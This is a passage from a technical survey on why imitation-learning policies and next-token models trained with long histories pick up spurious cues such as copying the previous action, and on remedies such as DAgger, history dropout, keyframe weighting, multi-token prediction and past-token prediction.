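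A traffic-light policy that combines its reading of the light with its last action can get stuck in the same way. The driver never brakes on green, so in the recordings, braking at the last step means that the light was red at that step. Suppose the policy has braked through ten green readings in a row. Judged by that pattern, its own braking implies that the first nine were misreadings, which leaves only the newest as evidence that the light has changed. That evidence is weak. If misreadings are independent, each recorded episode contains on average one false green reading among the 50 red steps, and 0.98 correct readings at the step when the light turns green. Braking is therefore still slightly the better guess, and a policy that always takes the more likely action keeps braking.

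In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) expect this problem to do little harm when the world's responses reveal most of the hidden fact, and a lot when the expert's choices do. They distinguish this hidden-information setting from the fully observed setting of the 2019 brake-light paper.

More recordings do not help, because the prize is in the left box in every recording where the expert opens the left box. None of them shows what happens after an uninformed choice. Ortega and colleagues conclude that the bias persists no matter how much data there is or how expressive the model is. This is a serious problem for the view that scale removes spurious correlations, but it applies only when the observations leave the hidden fact uncertain.

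In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) describe a language model that generates "Maxwell" as a guess at who wrote a research paper. The guess then becomes part of the model's input, where it resembles text by someone who knew who the author was, so the model may later repeat it as fact. They argue that a larger model trained on more of the same data would have the same problem, but they prove in a simplified setting that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions eliminates the error.

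### Why the source of the data matters

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, asked when a longer history can make up for a learner not having information that the expert had. In their setting, a hidden context, such as which bandit arm is best, stays fixed throughout an episode. They found that a longer history can make up for the missing information under two conditions.

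*Identifiability* means that a long enough history reveals what matters about the context. In this version of the slot machine, the learner is told whether each pull was correct, but this feedback is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong exactly half the time, it carries no information, and no method can find the best arm.

*Recoverability* means that an expert who took over after a mistake could correct it with limited loss of performance. In a bandit problem, pulling the wrong arm wastes one turn. A coffee robot that misses a scoop can scoop again, but if it has already ground half the beans and poured the water, the coffee will be weak.

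Let the gap be the average reward per step by which the learner falls short of the expert in very long episodes. For a learner that trains on its own rollouts with corrections from the expert, they proved that

$$\text{gap} \le H\,\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty),$$

where $H$ is the most that one mistake can cost and $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(\infty)$ measures how far the learner still differs from the expert late in its own episodes. For a learner limited to recordings, the bound is

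$$\text{gap} \le \sum_{t} \left[\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t) + \delta(t)\right].$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t)$ measures the difference on the expert's histories at step $t$, and $\delta(t)$ covers what is still unknown given the history. Early mistakes drop out of the first bound but stay in the second permanently. For some problems the gap is about as large as the second bound, even if the learner's error on the expert's histories eventually vanishes.

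The slot machine is one such problem. Swamy and colleagues simulated five arms with an expert who chose correctly 80% of the time and feedback that was wrong 30% of the time. After 2,000 pulls, the learner limited to recordings was still right only about one time in five, no better than chance, because it kept repeating the first arm it had tried. Each time it repeated a wrong arm, it multiplied that arm's odds against the best one by 16, because an expert would rarely choose that arm by mistake. The mostly negative feedback multiplied those odds by only about 0.7 on average. Training on rollouts leads a learner to give its own pulls no weight as evidence, and a simulated learner that did so matched the expert's 80%.

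Shortening the history would not have helped. A learner with no history cannot repeat its first choice, but it also has no record of which arms worked, so it too stays at one in five.

Rollouts change which rule fits the data best. In DAgger, the policy acts, the expert labels each step with the correct action, and the developers retrain on the recordings and the labeled rollouts together. If the traffic-light copier drives one episode, the expert labels its last 50 steps "throttle". Over one recording and this rollout, copying the last action is right at 149 of 200 steps and reading the light is right at 196, so training now favors reading the light.

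Swamy and colleagues saw a similar contrast with simulated running robots. The expert knew the target speed, but in one task the learner received only a signal showing whether it was above or below that speed. Giving the learner the last five steps made behavior cloning worse on average. DAgger showed no such sharp decline, and given enough time it predicted the expert's actions better with the history than without it.

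They call interaction with the environment "both necessary and sufficient" to prevent this kind of failure, but it isn't always necessary. Vuorio and colleagues proved that recordings alone can be enough if there are infinitely many of them, each infinitely long, and every combination of situation and action keeps recurring in each. A learner can then work out how the world behaves in each recording and use only that as evidence about the context. No real dataset comes close to meeting these conditions, and their practical method collects extra data with the learner's own policy, though it doesn't need an expert to label that data.

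Rollouts don't guarantee success in practice either. With DAgger, Lee's drone completed missions for the first time, succeeding in 21.1% of them, but its success rate fell to 12.8% after a second round. The policies still copied the last command when Lee tested them on the expert's frames. Their error in situations they reached themselves stayed near 0.5 meters per second, so they never had the low late error that the first bound depends on. Lee trained each version only once, so the drop between rounds may be partly luck.

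The choice of inputs can matter as much as the source of the data. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, tested simulated robots in tasks such as a maze where a hidden wind disturbs both the robot and its compass. Three standard methods that train by interacting with the environment achieved at most 1.3% of the expert's success rate. Two of these methods reached about 90% when they used a short history without the misleading inputs, and even behavior cloning reached 74% with such a history. But the wind changed between training and use, which Swamy and colleagues' bounds do not cover, and the method relied on a known causal structure to decide which inputs to drop. Deciding what to drop is much harder with camera images, which do not come with a labeled list of relevant variables.

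## Theory: why large-scale next-token training might reduce the reliance

On the optimistic view, nobody has to decide which inputs to drop, because a model trained on enough varied data learns to ignore the useless ones. The argument begins with a result from information theory. Let $Y$ be the next action or token, and let the conditional entropy $H(Y \mid \text{history})$ be the average uncertainty about $Y$, in bits, that remains once the history is known. Then

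$$H(Y \mid \text{longer history}) \le H(Y \mid \text{shorter history}).$$

The difference is the information that the extra history adds about $Y$, which can be zero but never negative. Suppose that, from the current camera frame alone, the coffee robot is equally likely to need another scoop or the lid, which is one bit of uncertainty. A history that shows how many scoops landed reduces the uncertainty to zero, and an extra hour of footage of an empty kitchen leaves it at zero. More history therefore never makes an ideal predictor worse on average.

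Training with log loss pushes a model toward this ideal. The lowest possible average log loss is the conditional entropy, which a predictor reaches by outputting the true probabilities. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) relates language models' loss to this entropy and discusses measurements in which the loss fell very slowly as the context grew.

Trained models fall short of the ideal, so *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) splits their loss into two parts:

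$$\text{loss} = \text{Bayes risk} + \text{approximation loss}.$$

The Bayes risk is the loss of the ideal predictor, which depends only on the language and on how much context is visible. The approximation loss comes from how the trained model differs from the ideal predictor, and it depends partly on dataset size. A longer context can only lower the Bayes risk, but it can raise the approximation loss, for instance by adding chance correlations. If more data shrinks the approximation loss, longer contexts should start to reduce the total loss once the dataset is large enough.

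However, both parts are averages over data like the training data, where following the clock or copying the last action can predict the expert's actions very well. The optimistic view is therefore incomplete without also explaining why training on the recordings would lead a model to use the causal feature instead.

### Cues that sometimes fail

Suppose the lid and another scoop are each the right choice half the time, and the cue is whether the operator has just rested the arm. If the cue agrees with the right action 95% of the time, a model that relies only on the cue does best by giving its answer a probability of 0.95, for an average loss of 0.29 bits. If it gives 0.999 instead, its loss is about 10 bits each time the cue fails, and its average loss rises to 0.50 bits. A model that counts scoops correctly has a loss of zero, so training still rewards learning to count as long as the cue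 sometimes fails in the data.

Varied data make the cue fail more often. Suppose it agrees with the right action 95% of the time in one source that makes up 5% of the data, and 50% of the time everywhere else. Its overall agreement is

$$0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.50 = 0.5225,$$

or 52.25%. In the one source, knowing the cue reduces the loss by 0.71 bits per decision. Over the whole mixture, it reduces the loss by only 0.0015 bits, almost 500 times less, while the count still saves a full bit in every source. The cue's correlation with the right action is now 0.045. By the earlier formula, the strongest chance correlation among 1,000 irrelevant features would exceed that in any dataset of fewer than about 7,000 independent examples.

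However, a model may be able to identify the source of its input. It can then use the cue in that source and ignore it elsewhere, which saves 0.036 bits per decision on average, about 24 times as much as using the cue everywhere. A longer history makes the source easier to identify because it often contains more clues. Suppose the source is one laboratory, and the history contains independent clues that are each twice as likely there as elsewhere, such as the color of the table. Five such clues raise the probability of that laboratory from 5% to 63%, and the cue's expected agreement to 78%. Ten clues raise them to 98% and 94%.

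Whether the model then makes mistakes depends on how accurately it detects the causal feature. If its count is right 98% of the time, the odds in favor of the count are 49 to 1, which outweighs the cue's 19 to 1. If its count is right only 90% of the time, the odds are 9 to 1, and the best guess in that laboratory is the one the cue predicts. The robot will make mistakes if a new operator there doesn't rest the arm.

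*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* analyzes this problem for camera viewpoints. In a simulated scene, three policies trained on a large collection of robot datasets received the instruction to put a spoon on a towel. All of them consistently went for a can of coke instead, a task that appears only in a different dataset from the one with the spoon. For two equally large datasets with no task or viewpoint in common, the paper measures the link between task and viewpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

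$$\frac{4}{C+4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies of the tasks and viewpoints within each dataset. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, $C$ is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, $C$ is 8 and the link falls to a third. But the viewpoint still identifies the dataset and so still rules out half the tasks. The measure falls because there is more left to know about the task, and the viewpoint gives away exactly as much as before.

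Overlap between the datasets works better. In a test with a real robot arm, the researchers trained a policy on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised this to 75%. Adding viewpoints without overlap can reduce success. In simulation, it fell to zero when the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but shared none between tasks. Similarly, the useful recordings for the coffee robot are those from the same laboratory in which resting the arm isn't correlated with the lid.

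### Predicting everything instead of one label

Next-token training also makes the model predict more than ordinary classification does. A classifier that relies on a spurious cue soon gets most of its examples right, and the few remaining errors provide little training signal for learning the causal feature. A next-token model has to predict the whole input, so it keeps learning about every part of it.

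Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this idea in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* by training models to generate an entire image or text for a given label. They then classified each new input by choosing the label that made the input most probable. In one benchmark, the task is to identify whether a person in a photo is blond. Very few of the photos show blond men, so classifiers tend to use gender as a cue. On the group each model handled worst, the generative model was 69.4% accurate and a standard classifier was 50.5% accurate. On a benchmark of online comments, the generative model was also more accurate on its worst group (61.4% against 53.3%), but less accurate on ordinary test data (79.8% against 90.6%).

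A robot policy trained on next tokens still predicts its action directly from the history, whereas Li and colleagues' method picks the action that would make the history most probable. Their results therefore support the claim that predicting everything helps a model learn the causal feature more than the claim that the model will then use it.

### Learning from other agents' experiments

Recordings of someone working out what causes what can also teach a model how to do it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, built an environment with five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed every episode. An expert first set each variable to a high or low value and observed the effect on the others. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and took the best action. A transformer with enough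 memory for a whole episode learned to imitate the expert by behavior cloning, without acting during training.

D never influenced E in the training episodes, even indirectly, but in the test episodes the main influence on E ran through D. The trained agent carried out the experiments, used the new link and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than those of several simpler rules, including going by correlations and repeating the action that had given the highest value. It did much worse when the researchers removed the experiments or let it only watch the variables.

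In Ortega and colleagues' two-box example, the expert knew where the prize was. Lampinen and colleagues' expert starts out ignorant of the hidden network and chooses its experiments without regard to it, so only the results of the experiments, not the choice of them, carry information about the network. An agent that imitates this expert can therefore interpret its own experiments exactly as it interpreted the expert's.

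The agent needed varied training data to do this. The original data included 1,277 network structures. With 428 structures, the agent did worse on new networks, and with 195 it did poorly and overfitted, even though each structure could appear with infinitely many strengths of influence. More episodes with the same few structures would probably not have helped.

Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in a language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. In a text game, the model had to work out by experiment whether color, shape or texture earned a reward. After seeing four example games where only two of these properties mattered, it could play a game where the third mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

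These were small, tidy problems, and the researchers stress that learning by acting is often more effective. Still, ordinary recordings contain some of the same material, such as operators missing a scoop and trying again. Torne and colleagues also trained *MEM* on data that included policy rollouts and human corrections.

### A shortcut that next-token training can create

In next-token training, the model normally receives the correct earlier tokens at every step, even where it would have predicted different ones. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that this can prevent a model from learning to plan.

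Their task uses a star-shaped graph in which several paths lead outward from a central node. The model receives a shuffled list of the links, the central node and a goal at the end of one path, and must write out the path from the center to the goal. Only the first step involves a choice, which is easy to make by tracing the path back from the goal, because every node has only one node before it.

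During training, however, the model sees the correct first node when it predicts the second, and the correct second node when it predicts the third, so it only has to look up the one link that leads onward. Once it can do that, the first node is the only remaining source of error. To get the first node right, the model has to chain several lookups backward from the goal, and a chain with even one wrong lookup does not reduce the error. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the time needed to find the right chain can grow exponentially with the length of the path.

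The researchers trained two transformers and a model with a different architecture on 200,000 examples. The models found the right path 49% to 50% of the time with two paths, 19% to 20% with five, and 8% to 10% with ten, so they were guessing. When the researchers supplied a random first node on these graphs, the models followed that path to its end at least 96% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

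Accuracy on single tokens largely hides the failure. Suppose there are two paths, each with four nodes after the center. A model that guesses the first node and looks up the other three gets 87.5% of the tokens right when it is given the correct earlier tokens, but it gets only half of the complete paths right.

The previous node and the list of links really do determine the next node, so the shortcut is not a spurious correlation in the strict sense. It is harmful because of what the model fails to learn. The model makes its mistake at the first step, before its history contains any of its own output, so feedback is not the cause. The input contains everything an ideal predictor needs, so the failure is entirely approximation loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that even unlimited data of the same kind would not remove the shortcut.

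#### Predicting several tokens at once

Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct earlier tokens with blanks, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. A pretrained transformer solved four of six kinds of graph almost perfectly but failed completely on the other two. The smaller models mostly failed. Training the models to write the path backward from the goal worked in almost every case.

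In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) still gave the model the correct earlier tokens during training, but trained it to predict the next two tokens at each step. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, accuracy reached 100% with 500,000 examples, while ordinary next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used. The extra prediction helps because, at the first step, the model has to predict the second node without seeing the first, so it can't just look up a link. For a simplified two-layer network, the researchers proved that this training teaches the first layer to find the goal and the second to find the node before it.

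Another experiment used a tree that branches at every node, so the previous node no longer determines the next one. Ordinary next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, which supports the idea that the shortcut had been limiting it. Predicting several tokens still did better in most settings, so it seems to do more than block the shortcut.

Multi-token prediction isn't a complete solution. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that predicting up to four tokens failed on a graph with five paths of length five, but that training the model to predict the order of the upcoming tokens solved the task.

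#### How general is the failure?

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, shows that the failure depends on details of the task. Small transformers failed on the original task even with 100 million freshly generated examples. But models could learn to solve small graphs through ordinary next-token training when path lengths varied, when the goal could be any node along the path, or when some earlier answer tokens were hidden. The first two changes leave the shortcut available, so training can succeed without blocking it. Frydenlund argues that all these changes help by breaking the problem into parts, since a model that has learned to trace back two steps has less to learn about tracing back three.

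This is good evidence for the optimistic view, because variety helped after a very large amount of uniform data had failed. However, none of the changes kept working as the graphs grew. Results also depended on the setup. Varying the goal worked in only 3 of 20 runs with a fixed dataset and other original settings.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, had the model memorize one huge graph during training instead of listing the graph's links in the input. Next-token training then worked on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, with accuracy as high as 100% on goals whose full paths the model had never seen. The model had learned similar internal representations for nodes on the same path, so it could choose the first step by comparing the goal with the nodes next to the center. This is only partly encouraging for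 long histories, because a history reaches the model through its input, and next-token training had failed when the graph was in the input.

Researchers are also changing how models receive earlier tokens in more realistic tasks. In *Soft Teacher Forcing*, Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) blended each correct earlier token with the model's own prediction of it. This raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points across seven language models. Fahes, Schmid and Arnab did not test for shortcuts, so the gain may not come from reduced reliance on them. Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear whether the failure they found extends to ordinary text.

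### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different results from four changes: adding more data of the same kind, adding more varied data, removing feedback, and intervening on something in the history that shouldn't matter, such as the time stamps. Researchers can remove feedback by testing the model on recorded histories, so that its outputs never become its inputs. A policy that follows the clock and one not trained on missed scoops may both do well without feedback, but changing the time stamps should shift the first policy's actions in a predictable direction.

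| Explanation | Add similar data | Add varied data | Remove feedback | Edit irrelevant history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance correlations | Fewer failures | Fewer failures | Failures remain | Output changes if the edit alters the cue |
| Missing histories | Slow improvement, or none if the cases never occur | Helps if it includes the missing cases | Most failures disappear | Output may change, in no consistent direction |
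| Built-in cue, such as elapsed time | Little or no help | Helps if the cue also fails in sources the model can recognize | Most failures disappear | Output follows the cue |
| Model treats its own actions as evidence | No help | Helps if it includes experiments or corrections | Failures disappear | Little change unless the edit alters past actions |
| Diluted attention | Little help | Helps if it includes longer examples | Failures remain | Shortening helps; swapping one neutral filler for another does little |
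| Shortcut through the correct earlier tokens | No help | Helps if it includes easier versions of the problem | Failures at the first step remain | Little change |

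## Early experiments: history lowers held-out error and worsens driving and control

When researchers gave early driving policies a record of the car's recent movement, the policies often predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. The clearest figures come from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), which mainly tested whether an overhead view of nearby cars and pedestrians, reconstructed from a dashboard camera, helps a policy drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The game's navigation system was the expert and supplied 2.5 million training frames. In one variation, the researchers drew the car's past positions into the overhead view.

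Their held-out measure, which they call perplexity, is the average log loss on expert recordings. (The word usually means the exponential of that loss, which is never below 1.) A loss of 0.989 means the model typically gave the expert's action a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.834 means 43%. The driving measures come from ten rollouts at each of eight locations. If the car got stuck or stood still for 30 seconds, the game's driver took over, and this counted as an intervention.

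| Overhead view | Past positions | Held-out loss | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North always up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North always up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

In both views, history lowered the held-out loss but worsened every driving measure. The distances, presumably in meters, don't match the intervention rates, since 1.30 interventions per 100 meters would mean one every 77 meters. Averaging over rollouts may explain the mismatch. Collision rates also varied widely, so the direction of the differences is more reliable than their size.

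Most ordinary problems would worsen both the held-out loss and the driving. A network that had memorized its training frames, for example, would also do badly on held-out ones. When Wang and colleagues drew a road map into the overhead view instead of the past positions, the held-out loss got slightly worse and so did the driving. With history, the loss improved but the driving got worse, as happens with the traffic-light copier. De Haan and colleagues later cited these figures as strong evidence of causal confusion. But nobody edited the recorded path to see how the policy's actions changed, so the figures don't show which cue the policy used.

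Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, had already described a likely shortcut. They trained a policy for the self-driving company Waymo on about 26 million examples from 60 days of real driving, with up to eight seconds of the car's past positions in the input. They warned that such a policy can learn to stop at a stop sign only when its past positions show that it is already slowing down, so it would never stop when driving on its own. To prevent this, they used *history dropout*, erasing the past positions in half of the training examples so that the policy had to learn to brake from other cues. All the models they compared used it, so the paper doesn't measure how much it helped. In simulated scenes, the final policy responded correctly both with the stop signs present and with them removed.

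*ChauffeurNet* also reports a case, unrelated to history, in which the policy with lower held-out error drove worse. A plain imitator had lower held-out error than the final policy, which had also trained on artificially disturbed driving and on penalties for collisions. When the car started off-center on the approach to a curve, the final policy recovered in all 20 tests and the plain imitator in none. This pattern is therefore a sign of distribution shift in general, and attributing it to history requires comparing results with and without history, as in the game.

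### More data and more standing still

The fault can appear with almost no history. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) gave their policy a single image and the car's current speed. In recordings from CARLA, a city driving simulator, low speed predicts no throttle, and the policy tended to stop and then fail to start again, which they named the inertia problem.

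They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations. With more data, a larger share of test drives failed because the car stood still, and in most conditions the best policy was trained on only 10 hours. This agrees with the theory that more data of the same kind does not remove a cue built into that data. All the recordings came from one town and one scripted driver, so the experiment did not test the effect of more varied data.

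Codevilla and colleagues then trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual signs of speed, such as free space ahead. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to start moving again after stopping.

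### Planting the cue on purpose

A car's past positions carry many kinds of information. De Haan and colleagues isolated one by adding only the previous action to the input. They used MountainCar (the task with the car in a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and three Atari games. In the first two tasks, the comparison policy received random noise in place of the previous action, so both inputs had the same size. In the games, a number in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. Each pair of policies had the same network design and demonstrations.

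Policies that did not see the previous action approached the expert's reward as the number of demonstrations grew, while policies that saw it needed many more demonstrations to reach the same reward, or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had lower held-out error but also earned a lower reward.

This comparison is very clean because the researchers knew the false cue and changed nothing else. But they added the cue themselves, in a form much easier to read than anything in a camera image, so the experiment can't show how often policies learn to use such cues when nobody adds them. The damage depends on how well the network trains. Spencer and colleagues, who reject the causal diagnosis, report that behavior cloning gave reasonable results when they repeated these experiments with stronger optimization and different kinds of models.

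#### Testing guesses about the causes

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to try different guesses about which inputs matter. Each guess $G$ is a list with a 1 or 0 for every input, where a 0 hides that input from the policy. During training, a single network receives a new random $G$ repeatedly, along with the inputs it leaves visible, and so learns to act under every guess.

Hopper has 14 inputs here, which allows 16,384 guesses, too many to test one by one. The researchers therefore assume that each visible input changes the reward by a fixed amount:

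$$\text{reward} \approx b + \sum_i w_i G_i.$$

The method runs the policy for an episode under one guess, records the total reward, re-estimates the weights $w_i$, and draws the next guess, favoring inputs with high weights. If seeing the previous action lowers the reward, that input's weight becomes negative and the method hides it from the policy.

After a few dozen episodes, this remedy identified the correct causes in MountainCar and Hopper and recovered most of the lost reward. A rival method, which trains a policy until its rollouts resemble the demonstrations, did equally well on Hopper but needed about 1,500 episodes. In a second version of the remedy, an expert labels the situations in which the guesses disagree most. This version needed far fewer labels than DAgger but didn't work on the Atari games.

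Images don't come divided into separate input variables, so for the games another network first compressed each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong, the numbers the method hid encoded the digit in the corner, and those it kept encoded the ball and paddles. The method depends on the compression keeping causes separate from incidental features. When the researchers deliberately blended MountainCar's three inputs, the score fell from −137 to −145 with rollouts and from −140 to −165 with expert labels.

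### Looking for copying that nobody planted

Wen and colleagues looked for the same fault in six simulated robot tasks without adding the previous action to the policy's input. They hid the robots' velocities and gave the policy the joint positions in the two latest frames. The policy needs both frames to work out the velocities, but the frames also reveal roughly what the robot just did.

To detect copying, they introduced a measure of *action predictability*, which Torne and colleagues took up again in 2025 for newer robot policies. A small network $g$ learns to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine actions alone, without any observations. The measure is its average squared error on rollouts that it hasn't seen:

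$$\text{error} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(a_{t-1}, \dots, a_{t-9}) - a_t \rVert^2\right].$$

A low error means that someone could predict the robot's actions without knowing what it has observed. The clone was more predictable than the expert in all six tasks. For Humanoid, a simulated human body that has to walk or run, the error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for its clone. For the four-legged Ant, it was 0.069 for the expert and 0.0066 for the clone.

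This predictability is a symptom of copying, but it can have other causes. Some HalfCheetah clones, which control a two-legged runner, never started moving, and a motionless robot is predictable whatever made it fail. If the expert's actions contain random noise, a clone that averages the noise out will also be more predictable. Wen and colleagues report that the more predictable clones earned a smaller share of the expert's reward, but the pattern is only approximate across the six tasks. The Ant clone was ten times as predictable as its expert and still earned 75% of the expert's reward.

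#### An adversary that searches for the previous action

Deleting all trace of the previous action would delete too much, because the next action is usually almost the same. Wen and colleagues' remedy is more selective. An encoder network turns the two frames into a list of numbers, $e_t$, from which another part of the policy predicts the next action, $a_t$. A third network, the adversary, tries to work out the previous action from $e_t$, and the encoder learns to make it fail. The adversary also receives the correct next action, so the encoder is in effect maximizing

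$$H(a_{t-1} \mid e_t, a_t),$$

the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the next one is known. The encoder gains nothing by hiding what the two actions have in common, so it removes only the rest. A further penalty, called an information bottleneck, discourages it from passing on any information that the policy doesn't need.

The table shows average rewards. The second column is the expert's prediction error divided by that of the two-frame clone.

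| Task | Expert's error ÷ clone's | One frame | Two frames | Two frames with the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38 | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 8 | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker2D | 5 | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Reacher | 5 | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

Two frames beat one in five of the six tasks, and the small drop for Humanoid is well within the variation between training runs, so history did not generally hurt here. The evidence for copying is how much the policies improved when the remedy discouraged it. Wen and colleagues also found that the remedy raised the held-out error in all six tasks while raising the reward. This is the reverse of the driving results, where adding history lowered the held-out error and worsened the driving.

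However, the bottleneck alone, which doesn't target the previous action, produced the whole gain for HalfCheetah and about half of it for Walker2D. Some of the improvement may therefore come from discarding useless information of any kind. The datasets were also small, from 1,000 recorded steps for HalfCheetah to 200,000 for Humanoid, and the gains were not significant when the policies took images as input.

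### When the history contains something the policy needs

In *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, the same group (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) moved on to camera images and a longer history of seven frames. They trained policies on CARLA recordings and tested them in dense traffic, with and without the car's speed in the input.

| Policy | Success with speed given | Success with speed hidden |
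|---|---|---|
| One frame | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Seven frames | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Seven frames, history dropout | 34.0% | 25.3% |
| Seven frames, adversary | 35.7% | 27.4% |
| Seven frames, DAgger with 120,000 expert queries | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Seven frames, extra weight on keyframes | 43.4% | 36.8% |

When the policy was given the speed, the extra frames contained little else of use and did more harm than good. They nearly tripled its success rate when the speed was hidden, because it then needed them, even though it still tended to copy. Whether history helps or hurts overall therefore depends on how much the current input leaves out. The drop from 42.7% to 33.0% is also less certain than it looks, because it comes from three training runs per policy and the single-frame results had a standard deviation of almost nine points.

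The last row of the table shows the group's new remedy. They trained a small network to predict the expert's next action from earlier actions alone. The 10% of frames where it did worst are the *keyframes*, such as the moment when a light turns green, and the remedy gives these frames five times as much weight in training. With the speed given, plain history raised the held-out error on keyframes from 0.042 to 0.048 and lowered it on the other frames from 0.0116 to 0.0102. The average error fell because there are nine times as many other frames. Breaking down held-out error by frame can therefore reveal copying that the average hides, without any rollouts.

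With the speed hidden, extra weight on keyframes also lowered the unweighted training error, from 0.022 to 0.017. Plain training minimizes that same error, so it did not find the better solution that the network could represent. In this case, copying was easier to learn than a rule that fit the recordings better. This is consistent with Spencer and colleagues' finding that stronger optimization helps.

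Seven frames is still a short history, and none of these experiments lengthened the history step by step. They compared policies with and without history, which often differed by a single frame or action. The experiments are good evidence that a short history can mislead a policy, but they don't show whether a longer one misleads it more.

History dropout did little in CARLA, and in five of Wen and colleagues' six robot tasks it did worse than plain two-frame cloning. Hiding parts of the history at random also hides useful parts. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) instead changes what is predicted from the history. One network sees all the frames and learns to predict the difference between the next action and the previous one. Copying the previous action amounts to predicting a difference of zero, which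 is wrong whenever the action should change, so the network has to learn which features of the frames predict a change. A second network chooses the action from the current frame and the first network's internal features, which stay unaffected by the second network's training. Chuang and colleagues report better results than all the earlier remedies they tested, both in CARLA with the speed hidden and in three robot tasks with camera images.

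## Robot policies trained on small datasets: experiments of 2025 and 2026

Early policies mostly predicted one action at a time from a few frames. Newer policies usually predict a sequence of actions, and researchers have begun to gradually lengthen the input history. The datasets are still small, from a dozen to about a thousand demonstrations of a single task.

### Diffusion policies and action chunks

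A *regression policy* outputs a single action, and training minimizes that action's squared distance from the expert's. If half the operators move the arm around the left side of the coffee grinder and half around the right, the action with the lowest error is the average of the two, which moves the arm into the grinder.

A *diffusion policy* instead learns to generate actions that an expert might plausibly have taken. In training, the developers blend an expert's action sequence $A$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

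$$A_k = \alpha_k A + \sigma_k \epsilon,$$

where a higher noise level $k$ means more noise and less of the original. The network receives $A_k$, the level $k$ and the recent observations $O$, and learns to predict the noise by minimizing

$$\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(A_k, k, O) \rVert^2.$$

When it runs, the policy starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time until a clean sequence remains. Depending on the starting noise, the arm goes left or right, but seldom down the middle.

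An *action chunk* is a sequence of actions that a policy predicts all at once. A policy might predict the next 16 actions, carry out the first eight without using new images, and then predict again from new images. The number of actions it carries out before predicting again is its *execution horizon*.

*Diffusion Policy* (2023), the paper that introduced the method, contains an early hint that long histories can hurt performance. History length made little difference when the policy received the exact state of the scene as numbers, but with camera images, performance fell as the history grew, especially with a convolutional network. Images contain far more incidental detail than a list of positions, so this fits the view that models latch onto such detail as the history grows, but images are also harder to learn from in general.

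### A policy that copies too little

Torne and colleagues tested whether copycat behavior persists in diffusion policies. They used Wen and colleagues' measure of action predictability, which is the error of a small network that predicts a robot's next action from its earlier actions alone. They divided the network's error on the expert's actions by its error on the policy's, so a ratio above 1 means the policy is more predictable than the expert. On three simulated tasks, regression policies with long histories scored above 1, as Wen and colleagues' clones had. Diffusion policies scored roughly 0.01 to 0.1, which means they were less predictable than the expert.

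Their remedy, *past-token prediction*, makes the policy output the actions it has already taken along with the ones to come. From the frames $o_{t-k}, \dots, o_t$, it predicts

$$\hat{a}_{t-k}, \dots, \hat{a}_t, \dots, \hat{a}_{t+h}.$$

The robot doesn't need the past actions, but to predict them correctly, the network has to infer from the frames how the arm has been moving. Wen and colleagues' adversary did nearly the opposite by training the policy to discard the previous action. With 16 frames of history, predicting all 16 past actions brought the ratio close to the expert's.

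The table shows success rates on six simulated tasks, averaged over three training runs. The policies without history received two frames, and the others received 16. The last two tasks require memory.

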